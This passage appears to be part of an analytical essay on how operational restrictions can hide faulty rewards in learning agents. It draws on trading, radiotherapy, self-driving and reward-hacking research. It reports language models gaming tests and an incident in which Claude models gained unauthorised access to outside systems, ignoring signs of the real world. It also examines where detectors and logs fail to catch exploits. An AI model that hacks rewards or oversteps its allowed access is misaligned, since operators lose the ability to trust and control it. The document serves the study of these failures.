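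When the researchers closed some of the loopholes, the model switched to the ones that still earned reward. When they based the reward on the complete tests, the hacking subsided, but the model could still explain how to exploit the old tests if asked. It quickly resumed hacking when they restored the flawed reward. This is only indirect evidence about restrictions, because the researchers changed the reward and not the agent's freedom to act, but it shows that a model can stop hacking for a while without losing the ability.

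### More steps between reviews

An operator can also give an agent more freedom by letting it act for longer before anyone checks or resets it, which gives small errors in the proxy more time to add up. An agent with discount factor γ has an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 1,000 when γ is 0.999. If the proxy is wrong by 0.01 per step, always in the same direction, the total error is 0.1 over the shorter horizon and 10 over the longer one.

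A longer horizon can also make exploits worthwhile when their reward comes late. Suppose the fund's agent can give up 1 unit of proxy reward now to spend 50 days quietly building a large holding, then push up the closing price at the end of the quarter for a proxy reward of 10. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, that later reward is worth only 0.05 at the start, so the agent doesn't carry out the plan. With γ at 0.999, it is worth 9.5. The plan becomes worthwhile when γ passes about 0.955, an effective horizon of 22 days. A rule that closes every position overnight would block the plan at any value of γ, and lifting that rule would make it possible again.

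*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a related result about agents that plan with an imperfect model of their environment. The model might, for example, be a simulator in which a loss stop always sells at exactly a 5 percent loss. Let δ be the largest error in the probability that the model gives to any outcome of the next step. Let ε be the size of mistake that the designer can tolerate, when each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. If

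$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}<\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}}$$

then no two policies exist for which the model prefers one by more than ε while reality prefers the other by more than ε.

If the simulator is wrong about the outcome in 2 percent of months and the fund tolerates a mistake worth one month's maximum reward, the guarantee covers a horizon of about seven months. Because of the square root, planning ten times further ahead requires a simulator that is a hundred times more accurate. The requirement grows this quickly because the chance that the simulator has already made an error rises with every step, and an error makes all the later rewards wrong as well.

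The theorem covers errors in the model and assumes that the reward is right. A similar but simpler calculation works for a wrong reward in a correctly modelled environment. If the proxy and true rewards differ by at most η on each step, their totals differ by at most η times the effective horizon, so they cannot seriously conflict while the horizon is no longer than ε/η. Reward errors accumulate in proportion to the horizon, more slowly than model errors. To use this limit, though, the fund must know the largest error on any action the agent can take. In the three-action example, the proxy is wrong by 8 about pushing up the closing price, so even a horizon of one step is safe only for a fund that can tolerate a mistake of 8.

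Experiments with language models also suggest that agents hack more on longer tasks. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. The worst gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some tasks departed from this trend. Giving agents more attempts to improve their code didn't reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it.

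*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in text games with deliberate loopholes. Hacking generally became more common as the games got harder. Models that could carry notes from one game to the next tended to keep hacking once they had started. An operator who wipes an agent's memory after every task would prevent this carry-over, but might not realise that the wipe acts as a restriction.

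### The same fault in two radiotherapy machines

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Its accidents are one of the best-documented cases of a fault that a restriction had kept harmless, although the machine had no learning agent and no reward. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and government records.

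The Therac-25 could treat patients with X-rays or an electron beam, which needed different settings. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had reused software from earlier machines, including the Therac-20. The Therac-20 also had mechanical interlocks that prevented unsafe operation and independent circuits that monitored the beam. AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware in the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

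In March 1986, a fast, experienced operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, then corrected it to "e" for electron. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed any correction finished within that time. Some parts of the machine followed the old entry and others the new one. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000. Three weeks later the same thing happened to another patient, and both men died. Before the first accident, the clinic had treated more than 500 patients on the machine over two years without a serious accident.

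Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, heard about the fault and tried to reproduce it on a Therac-20. He failed at first. But he had noticed that, ever since the centre acquired the machine, it had blown fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times in a week, and then run normally for months. The students made unusual corrections at the keyboard, and Borger traced the blown fuses to the same software fault. The Therac-20's protective circuits had stopped the beam from turning on.

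The Therac-20's interlocks worked, and the blown fuses were evidence of the software fault. But nobody connected the fuses with the software until patients had died on the Therac-25. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 contained routines from the Therac-20.

The company had also treated past use as evidence that the software was sound. Its 1983 safety analysis assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and excluded any that remained. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system in which software runs, so software that was safe in one machine may not be safe in another. The same reasoning applies to a trading policy that moves from an account with tight limits to one without them.

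The missing hardware interlocks were only part of the problem. A different software fault caused the January 1987 overdose, and AECL repeatedly told hospitals that overdoses were impossible. Interlocks like those on the Therac-20 would not have corrected the software faults or AECL's assurances, but they would have made the Tyler fault a nuisance instead of a fatal one.

### Test agents that reached real systems

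In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' computer systems. All four occurred during security exercises built by a partner company. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The exercises also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models, as is normal for this kind of test.

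Anthropic identified two kinds of misaligned behaviour. The models tended to dismiss evidence that they were dealing with the real world, and they continued with their task when doing so could cause harm. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated. Isolation would also have left these tendencies unseen in those runs, and Anthropic had seen no sign of misalignment this severe in its testing before release.

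This fits the pattern of masking, but nobody has shown that a wrong reward caused the behaviour. The incidents happened in tests, so success at the exercise was not rewarded in training. Anthropic searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. The behaviour appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training didn't directly reward it.

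Other evidence, however, suggests that flawed rewards may play a part. In simulated versions of such situations, Anthropic's models differed greatly in how often they tried to get past the boundaries of a test. The company suspects that reward hacking learned in training is the main reason, though it hasn't confirmed this. It also deliberately trained a model on tasks that encourage reward hacking. In a simplified re-creation of another company's incident, that model carried out an attack in 38 percent of runs, while none of eight production models did. Flawed rewards can evidently produce this kind of behaviour, but these results don't establish that they did so in the four incidents.

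Another possible explanation is that the instructions for the exercises did not specify which systems were off limits. Dharna and colleagues distinguish a flawed reward, which needs to be changed, from an environment with too few constraints, which needs to be improved. In the second case, the scoring may be reasonable but the agent finds a way round the intended challenge. They accept that the boundary between the two is fuzzy. The misconfiguration was clearly a fault in the environment. It is not yet known whether a training reward was also at fault, and Anthropic has arranged for METR to investigate the incidents independently.

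### How much freedom agents are getting

Retail investors can now let agents make trading decisions for them. Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull all introduced such services in 2026, and the personal-finance site Finder reviewed their disclosures. Robinhood gives the agent a separate account and notifies the customer of each trade, but does not supervise the agent. Public asks customers to approve each agent before it starts. Webull connects agents to the customer's main account, and its disclosures don't describe a separate one. All five companies leave the investment risk with the customer.

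A customer who approves an agent once, instead of approving each of its orders, has to judge in advance how it will behave. According to Finder, FINRA warned in its 2026 regulatory report that a badly designed reward function could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors. This warning addresses rewards more directly than FINRA's list of failings in firms' controls does.

Professional firms have been more cautious. In a June speech, *Agents of change*, the Bank of England's Sarah Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She doubts that a person can realistically be involved in every action an agent takes. She also worries that agents might worsen a market panic by responding to the same event in the same way, especially if their objectives drift from the original ones. The Bank is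 working with other central banks to simulate such herding. One question is whether markets need a mechanism like a circuit breaker or kill switch that could limit or stop trading everywhere at once.

A market-wide stop would address the combined effect of many firms' agents, which limits on single firms can't. Suppose 40 funds use copies of the same agent, and each fund caps its agent at 1 percent of the trading at the close. One agent can hardly move the price, but if all 40 have learned to buy in the last minute, they could account for 40 percent of the trading while every fund stays within its limit. Each cap weakens as more funds adopt the agent. But a stop that responds to a crash would not halt trading if the agents raised prices slightly every afternoon.

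Robots and vehicles go through a similar change when they lose the person on site. In 2020, Waymo opened its taxi service in Phoenix to the public without a driver. A supervisor on site can press a stop button, and a remote operator may be able to as well. But people on site also do things that nobody lists as safety measures. An attendant who passes the warehouse robot every hour might straighten the bins, pick up dropped parcels and notice that the bin with the highest count is empty. Without the attendant, the layout drifts and the robot's horizon grows from an hour to a whole shift.

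### Loosening a little at a time

Operators can't keep every agent under its initial limits forever, and loosening them gradually may reveal faults before they do much harm. Google planned to widen its cooling system's operating range this way, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to extend an agent's role only as it proves reliable. The three-action example partly supports this approach, since a small increase in a cap does only a little harm each day.

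A small harm is also hard to notice, however. Suppose the fund's agent has learned to push up the closing price, and the fund lets it do so in up to 1 percent of its decisions. The average loss is 0.06 per decision. If the fund's average result per decision also varies from day to day for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 1, the loss will take about 1,100 days to stand out by two standard errors. With a cap of 10 percent, the average loss is 0.6 and stands out after about 11 days. The daily average losses add up to about 67 by the time the fund notices the problem under the 1 percent cap, and to less than 7 under the 10 percent cap. The lower cap therefore leads to ten times the total loss, unless the fund looks directly for suspicious purchases instead of waiting for the losses to show.

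Abrupt changes pose a different problem because the earlier steps give no warning. In the 50-day plan example, the fund could raise γ from 0.9 to 0.95 and see no change because the plan still wouldn't pay, but at 0.96 it would. Pan and colleagues saw abrupt drops in four of their five failures and concluded that extrapolating from visible trends is not enough. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. For agents that maximised average speed, two of the three reported methods scored 53 and 55 percent, where guessing would score 50. The third scored 71 percent on these agents but only 57 percent on agents whose reward measured speed near the merge.

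Small steps would still help the fund here, because it would discover the plan at 0.96 rather than at 0.999, by which point the agent might have found several worse ones. But the fund would have to wait after each step for longer than the exploit takes to work, since a two-week trial can't reveal a plan that does its damage on day 50. The agent also has to keep learning during the trial, or the fund will test only for exploits the agent already knows.

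Recent work suggests that an abrupt change is sometimes predictable. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs in which small language models solved programming problems with a known loophole in the scoring. It defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts used the loophole. The initial rate of hacking did not reliably predict onset, since some models that rarely hacked at first reached it sooner than others that hacked more often. Repeated runs with identical settings also differed.

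They then built a simulator that tracks how each outcome in training changes the probability of later ones. Trained on ten runs of a smaller model, it predicted the typical onset for a model nearly seven times as large with an error of about 11 percent, compared with about 24 percent for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model. They also compared simulated training schedules and found one that delayed the onset by 97 percent. Beigi and colleagues found a different early warning in how well a model could answer questions about what the tests would accept and how to exploit them. Models that answered better hacked more later, even if they were hardly hacking yet.

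These are good reasons to think that hacking can build up before it is visible. But both groups trained models in environments whose loopholes they already knew, and they could check which solutions were genuine. The simulator also needed earlier runs in which hacking had occurred. A fund whose position limit has always prevented manipulation has no such runs, unless it creates them in a simulated market.

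The fund may be able to find warnings at less risk by investigating the actions its limits already block. The staff in Chicago could have investigated the blown fuses years earlier, at no risk to any patient. Gradual loosening also depends on investigating small faults, because an operator who treats each one as a nuisance will go on to loosen the limits further.

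## How to tell a hidden reward error from an absent one

An operator who is thinking of loosening a limit usually starts with the agent's record. Suppose the fund believes there is a 30 percent chance that its agent's reward is wrong. With a right reward, the agent gets through a year without visible trouble with probability 0.99. With a wrong one, that probability is 0.40 if nothing restricts the agent and 0.95 under a tight position limit. (All these figures are illustrative.) After a quiet year without the limit, the chance that the reward is wrong falls to

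$$\frac{0.30\times 0.40}{0.30\times 0.40+0.70\times 0.99}\approx 0.15$$

With the limit, 0.95 replaces 0.40 and the result is about 0.29, so the fund has learned almost nothing from the quiet year. If the error has an independent chance of showing each year, the fund needs about 22 quiet years with the limit to learn as much as it would from one quiet year without it. If the limit blocks the exploit completely, the fund cannot learn whether the error exists from any number of quiet years.

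Visible trouble is much more informative than its absence. Under the same limit, one year with visible trouble raises the probability that the reward is wrong from 30 percent to 68 percent, because trouble is five times as likely with a wrong reward as with a right one.

A quiet year under the limit also does little to settle disagreements. A trader who initially put the probability of a reward error at 5 percent would end at 4.8, and one who started at 60 would end at 59. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when a system has few or no failures, conclusions depend heavily on prior assumptions. It favours conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the beliefs they can justify and then make the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with them. If a fund can't say whether the probability of a quiet year under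 its limit, given a reward error, is 0.40 or 0.95, it would use 0.95.

The fund can learn more by looking at what the agent tries to do, or would do without the limit.

### Logging what the agent proposed

A useful log records the situation, the action the agent proposed, the action the system carried out and the rule that changed it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes such a log for a self-driving car's safety monitor, which either allows a planned movement or intervenes. If the monitor allows the movement, later sensor data usually show whether that was right. If it intervenes, it changes what happens next, so a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that the car needed to brake. Analysts have to use data logged before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without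 it.

Salako and Muhammad also show that failure counts that omit the type of failure can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to be cautious. A log that contains only "order rejected" would have a similar weakness. The fund needs to know the order's time, size and direction, and how many shares the agent already held.

A count of blocked proposals can mislead in either direction. Many agents explore by choosing at random some of the time. An agent that does so in 9 percent of its decisions, spread evenly over three actions, will propose pushing up the closing price at least 3 percent of the time even if its reward is right. The fund could learn more by comparing how often last-minute purchases were rejected on days when the agent held many shares and on days when it held few, because manipulating the close is profitable only with a large holding. If the rates were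 40 percent and 2 percent, random exploration would not explain the difference.

Some limits produce no rejections because they trim an order or stop a robot arm at a boundary. The fund should then record how often the limit binds, meaning how often the agent is at the limit. If a limit binds in 5 percent of all trading minutes, it should bind in the final minute on about 12 days in a 250-day year. If it binds in the final minute on 200 days, the fund should find out why.

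An empty log is harder to interpret, because an agent that trained with the block in place and earned nothing from blocked attempts may have stopped proposing the manipulation, even though the reward function still scores manipulation above an ordinary trade. The only blocked proposals would then be from early in training, so the fund has to keep its training logs as well as its deployment logs.

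Some shields remove forbidden actions before the agent chooses, as the software from Pranger and Könighofer can do throughout training. There is then no blocked choice to log, unless the software also records what the agent would have picked from the full list. Even that record may mean little, because an agent trained this way has no experience of the forbidden actions.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines a shield as interfering with an agent when it overwrites the agent's action, or when the action the agent would take without restrictions is not on the permitted list. By this definition, a shield never interferes with an agent if it permits everything or was built to permit what that agent already does. Zero interference can therefore occur when the reward is sound, when the agent has adapted to the shield, or when the shield doesn't cover the exploit.

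Changing the limits on an agent that has adapted to them can briefly reveal its preferences. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield had its first major update after 1,000 training episodes. The agent's reward dropped, then recovered as its policy adapted to the new shield. An operator who changes a limit should therefore check the log right away, before the agent adapts.

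### Running a new policy beside the live one

Before the fund replaces its agent's policy, it can run the new one in parallel. The new policy receives the same prices as the live one and chooses an order each minute, but the software records the order instead of sending it. The fund can therefore remove the position limit for the new policy at no risk and look at the orders that the limit would have stopped.

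The main weakness of this test is that the new policy's choices have no effect on the live account or the market. If the policy's input is the live account, which the limit keeps small, it never encounters the large holding that makes manipulation worthwhile. The fund can fix this by giving the policy an imaginary account that grows with its imaginary purchases. But those purchases don't move the real price, so the test can reveal an exploit the policy has already learned but can't show whether it would learn one from this reward.

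Comparing policies only by their individual actions can also miss differences that add up. If the new policy buys 50 more shares than the live one every minute, no single order looks unusual, but the difference reaches 19,500 shares over a 390-minute trading day. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for comparing policies by how often they reach each situation and take each action there, instead of only by the actions they choose. They tested both measures as penalties that keep an agent close to a base policy during training. The measure that included situations improved the true reward in every environment, while the action-only measure was difficult to tune in some. A parallel run can record the shares the new policy would have held, but not how other traders would have reacted.

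### Removing the restriction in simulation

A simulation can include those reactions. Byrd's spoofing experiment was a test of this kind because it compared the same reward with and without extra order types. The Snake games without a shield were another such test.

The fund would need to run its simulation without the limit in two ways. It can freeze the policy to find out whether the agent has already learned an exploit, and let the agent keep training to find out whether the reward leads to one. In both cases it must judge the results by something other than the proxy reward, such as the money left after the agent has sold all its shares.

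The exploit also has to be possible in the simulator. Many trading simulators replay historical prices, which don't respond to the agent's orders. The agent can't push up the closing price in such a simulator, so finding no manipulation there would be no evidence that the reward is correct. The fund can check for this by first running a simple hand-written policy that tries to manipulate the price. If that policy doesn't earn a high proxy reward, the simulator can't test for that exploit.

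One clean training run isn't enough either. If the agent has a 10 percent chance of discovering the exploit in each run, there is a 35 percent chance that it won't discover it in any of ten runs. Deng and colleagues found that language models began hacking sooner when they made more attempts at each problem, and that presenting problems from easy to hard made hacking worse. The fund should therefore test the training schedule it intends to use.

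Waymo has published a large real-world example in which a person was the restriction. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix with a trained operator at the wheel, and 65,000 miles without one. Whenever an operator had taken over, Waymo simulated what the car would have done otherwise by running the same version of the driving software from the car's position and speed at the moment of the takeover, using the recorded sensor data. If the simulated car's path crossed another road user's recorded path, Waymo then modelled how that person would have reacted.

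More than 99.9 percent of takeovers prevented no contact. The rest added 29 simulated contacts to the 18 real ones, and the simulated contacts included five of the eight most severe. Counting only the real contacts would have missed most of the contacts the cars would have had without an operator. These results show how much human oversight can change a safety record, but they aren't evidence of a wrong reward. Nearly all the contacts involved a mistake or rule violation by another road user.

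Schwall and colleagues describe these simulations as informative but not definitive. Each covers only the few seconds after a takeover, and the results depend on Waymo's own models of human reactions. A few seconds may be enough to study a collision, but the fund would have to simulate weeks of trading to find an exploit that begins with slowly building up a large holding. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), neither simulation alone nor driving alone is enough to decide that a vehicle is ready. Waymo also uses a closed test track to check, for example, that its simulated cars brake as hard as real ones.

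### Scoring behaviour before training

The fund can also test a reward without training an agent on it. Luo and colleagues, who studied the robot that opened the wrong drawer, propose a check that takes four steps:

1. Run the starting policy many times.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a known kind of failure or some other failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward under test.
4. Flag the reward if the known failure scores higher on average than the attempts it could replace.

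The check needs only 120 to 512 attempts, so a person could label them all by watching videos, whereas one training run takes 5,040. Luo and colleagues applied the check in nine studies, and it correctly predicted in each whether training would make the failure more common, although they made two of the predictions after training. When they scored the starting policy's trials on the real arm, wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all trials, so the check would have flagged the reward on real video too.

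The fund could do the equivalent by simulating some trading days, labeling those on which the agent pushed up the closing price, and comparing their average proxy reward with that of all days. This works only if the starting policy sometimes manipulates the price. If it does so on one day in 1,000, 512 simulated days have a 60 percent chance of including no examples. If the position limit stays on, the simulation may never produce one. The fund can instead write the manipulation by hand and score it, but only if it has already thought of that manipulation.

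*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) describes a way to find failures that nobody has thought of. Its method generates imaginary behaviour that a learned reward scores highly and asks a person to judge it. In a simple navigation task, this greatly reduced the share of neutral or unsafe positions that the reward wrongly treated as good. Other methods produced a reward that favoured continuing past the goal. Because the paper's method doesn't depend on what the starting policy does, it can test behaviour that a restriction blocks. But the person still has to recognise that the behaviour is bad, which is easier on a map than in a list of share orders.

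### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Pan and colleagues' comparisons with a trusted policy are part of POLYNOMALY, a benchmark for detecting reward hacking. A detector receives a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable but not optimal, and an unknown policy. It must decide, without seeing the true reward, whether the unknown policy is acceptable or problematic.

The benchmark contains 74 policies from the traffic and epidemic simulations, 38 of them problematic. One of the researchers labelled the policies by their true reward and left out ambiguous cases. The detectors ran each unknown policy and regularly compared the probabilities it gave to its possible actions with those the trusted policy would have given in the same situation. One way to measure the difference between two sets of probabilities, p and q, is the Hellinger distance, which Pan and colleagues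 define as

$$H=\tfrac12\sum_a\big(\sqrt{p(a)}-\sqrt{q(a)}\big)^2$$

This example uses the version of the distance for a finite list of actions. Suppose that in the last minute of trading the fund's trusted policy waits 90 percent of the time and buys 10 percent of the time, while a new policy does the reverse. The distance between them in that minute is 0.4. If the two policies agree in the other 389 minutes, the average distance over the day is only about 0.001, but the range (the largest distance minus the smallest) is 0.4. A detector that uses the average could easily miss this exploit, while one that uses the range would probably notice it.

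The table gives the probability that each detector ranks a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50 percent. The first detector uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, another measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

| Simulation and reward error | Average Jensen-Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
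|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of journey time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector did badly on at least one task, and none was best overall, so an operator would need to know the type of error to choose the right detector. The samples are also very small. The epidemic task had six problematic policies and seven acceptable ones, which makes 42 pairs, so each pair accounts for more than two percentage points.

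About half the policies in the benchmark were problematic, which also makes detection look more useful than it might be in practice. Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of bad policies and wrongly flags 20 percent of good ones. If half of all policies are bad, 80 percent of its alarms are correct, but if one in 50 is bad, only about 8 percent are.

A more basic problem is that an unusual policy may be a better one. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) trained three policies in each of four small grid worlds: a safe one, one that hacked the reward and one that maximised the true reward. It then looked for a penalty on distance from the safe policy that would make the third policy score highest. In many cases no such penalty existed, because any penalty strong enough to rule out the hack also ruled out the improvement.

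Later work on detection has mostly concerned language models. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) follows Pan and colleagues in treating a hack as an outlier, but applies this to groups of attempts at programming tasks. The benchmark varies the group size and the share of honest attempts. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines 92,761 rows from eleven public datasets and keeps some sources out of training to test whether detectors work on unfamiliar data.

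Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, infer the reward itself by comparing a language model's answers before and after training on human feedback. If a kind of answer has become three times as common, the training presumably rewarded it. Their inferred rewards correlated with the actual ones at 0.89 or higher. However, they need some known examples of hacking to identify the faulty parts of a reward.

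All these methods rely on behaviour that the agent can still carry out. If the fund compares two policies under the same position limit, neither can build a large holding, and a dangerous difference between them may never appear. If a block stops an action throughout training, the action can't become more common, so comparing behaviour before and after training gives no evidence about the reward for that action. The comparison is more useful in a simulation without the limit, but outsiders can rarely run one.

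### What public records contain

Outsiders depend on what companies and regulators publish. The table shows whether each main type of record includes the agent's objective, its blocked actions, or only the harm.

| Record | Objective | Blocked actions | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| California disengagement reports, now discontinued | No | The takeover, but not what the car would have done | No |
| California's new vehicle reports | No | Takeovers after a system failure | Yes |
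| US federal crash reports | No | No | Yes |
| Market regulators' enforcement cases | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes |
| AI incident databases | Only if somebody has investigated it | Rarely | Yes |

Disengagement reports were the closest thing to a public log of blocked actions. From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving vehicles to report when a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or other concern. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), the last annual set covered more than 9 million test miles. The DMV did not intend the reports for comparing companies. They also left out driving under deployment permits, which was a large omission because Waymo was providing over a million passenger trips a month in California by September 2025.

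New rules in April 2026 ended these reports. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports included routine and precautionary takeovers and did not provide meaningful safety insights. Companies must now report a takeover only if a malfunction or degradation kept the system from driving reliably. The change is reasonable, given how few takeovers prevented a contact in Waymo's simulations. But a car that does exactly what a wrong reward trained it to do may not be malfunctioning in this sense, so the company may not have to report it when a driver takes over as a precaution before the car does something unwise.

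The new rules also require companies to report driverless vehicles that get stuck in traffic lanes, which California's Department of Motor Vehicles had previously learned about only from news reports and social media (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). During testing, companies must report sudden braking on faster roads as well, including what kind of object seems to have triggered it. These reports give evidence about behaviour as well as harm, and regular braking for no good reason could be a sign of a bad objective.

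Federal reports are narrower, since NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, says the duty to report applies specifically to crashes. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports objects that companies can keep confidential the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the vehicle was within the conditions it was designed for. Without the software version, an outsider can't tell whether crashes became more common after an update. Some older reports also confused self-driving systems with driver assistance.

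Even the record of harm may be incomplete. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver knocked the person into its path. The Assembly reports that California revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused a video of the crash before the dragging began.

Restrictions can also change the public record. In November 2026, California banned Waymo's vehicles from state freeways after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). A year without freeway crashes under the ban would not show whether Waymo had fixed the problem, so the company would need other evidence, such as simulations or driving elsewhere.

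Market regulators' cases contain more detail but cover far fewer events. The notices on Citigroup's mistaken order give the value of the trades that hard blocks stopped, and the SEC's order on Knight Capital explains which software caused the losses. If a case involved a learning agent, investigators could demand its reward, but they would have little reason to publish it unless it mattered to the alleged breach. They also usually investigate only when they suspect a breach.

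Public collections such as the AI Incident Database depend largely on press reports and public submissions. They help find kinds of harm that nobody expected, but an exploit blocked by an action limit is unlikely to appear in them because it causes no harm to report.

A public record with no reward errors is therefore weak evidence that they are rare, because it would look much the same if many companies had them. It isn't evidence of hidden errors either. In the opening example, a quiet year under the limit slightly lowered the chance of a wrong reward, from 30 to 29 percent. A quiet year would raise that chance only if an agent with a wrong reward were more likely to have one than an agent with a right reward. That could happen if the agent had learned to avoid whatever triggers a report, but someone would have to show that it had. A trading firm's secrecy about its reward isn't evidence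 of an error either, since the firm has at least as much commercial reason to hide a good reward as a bad one.
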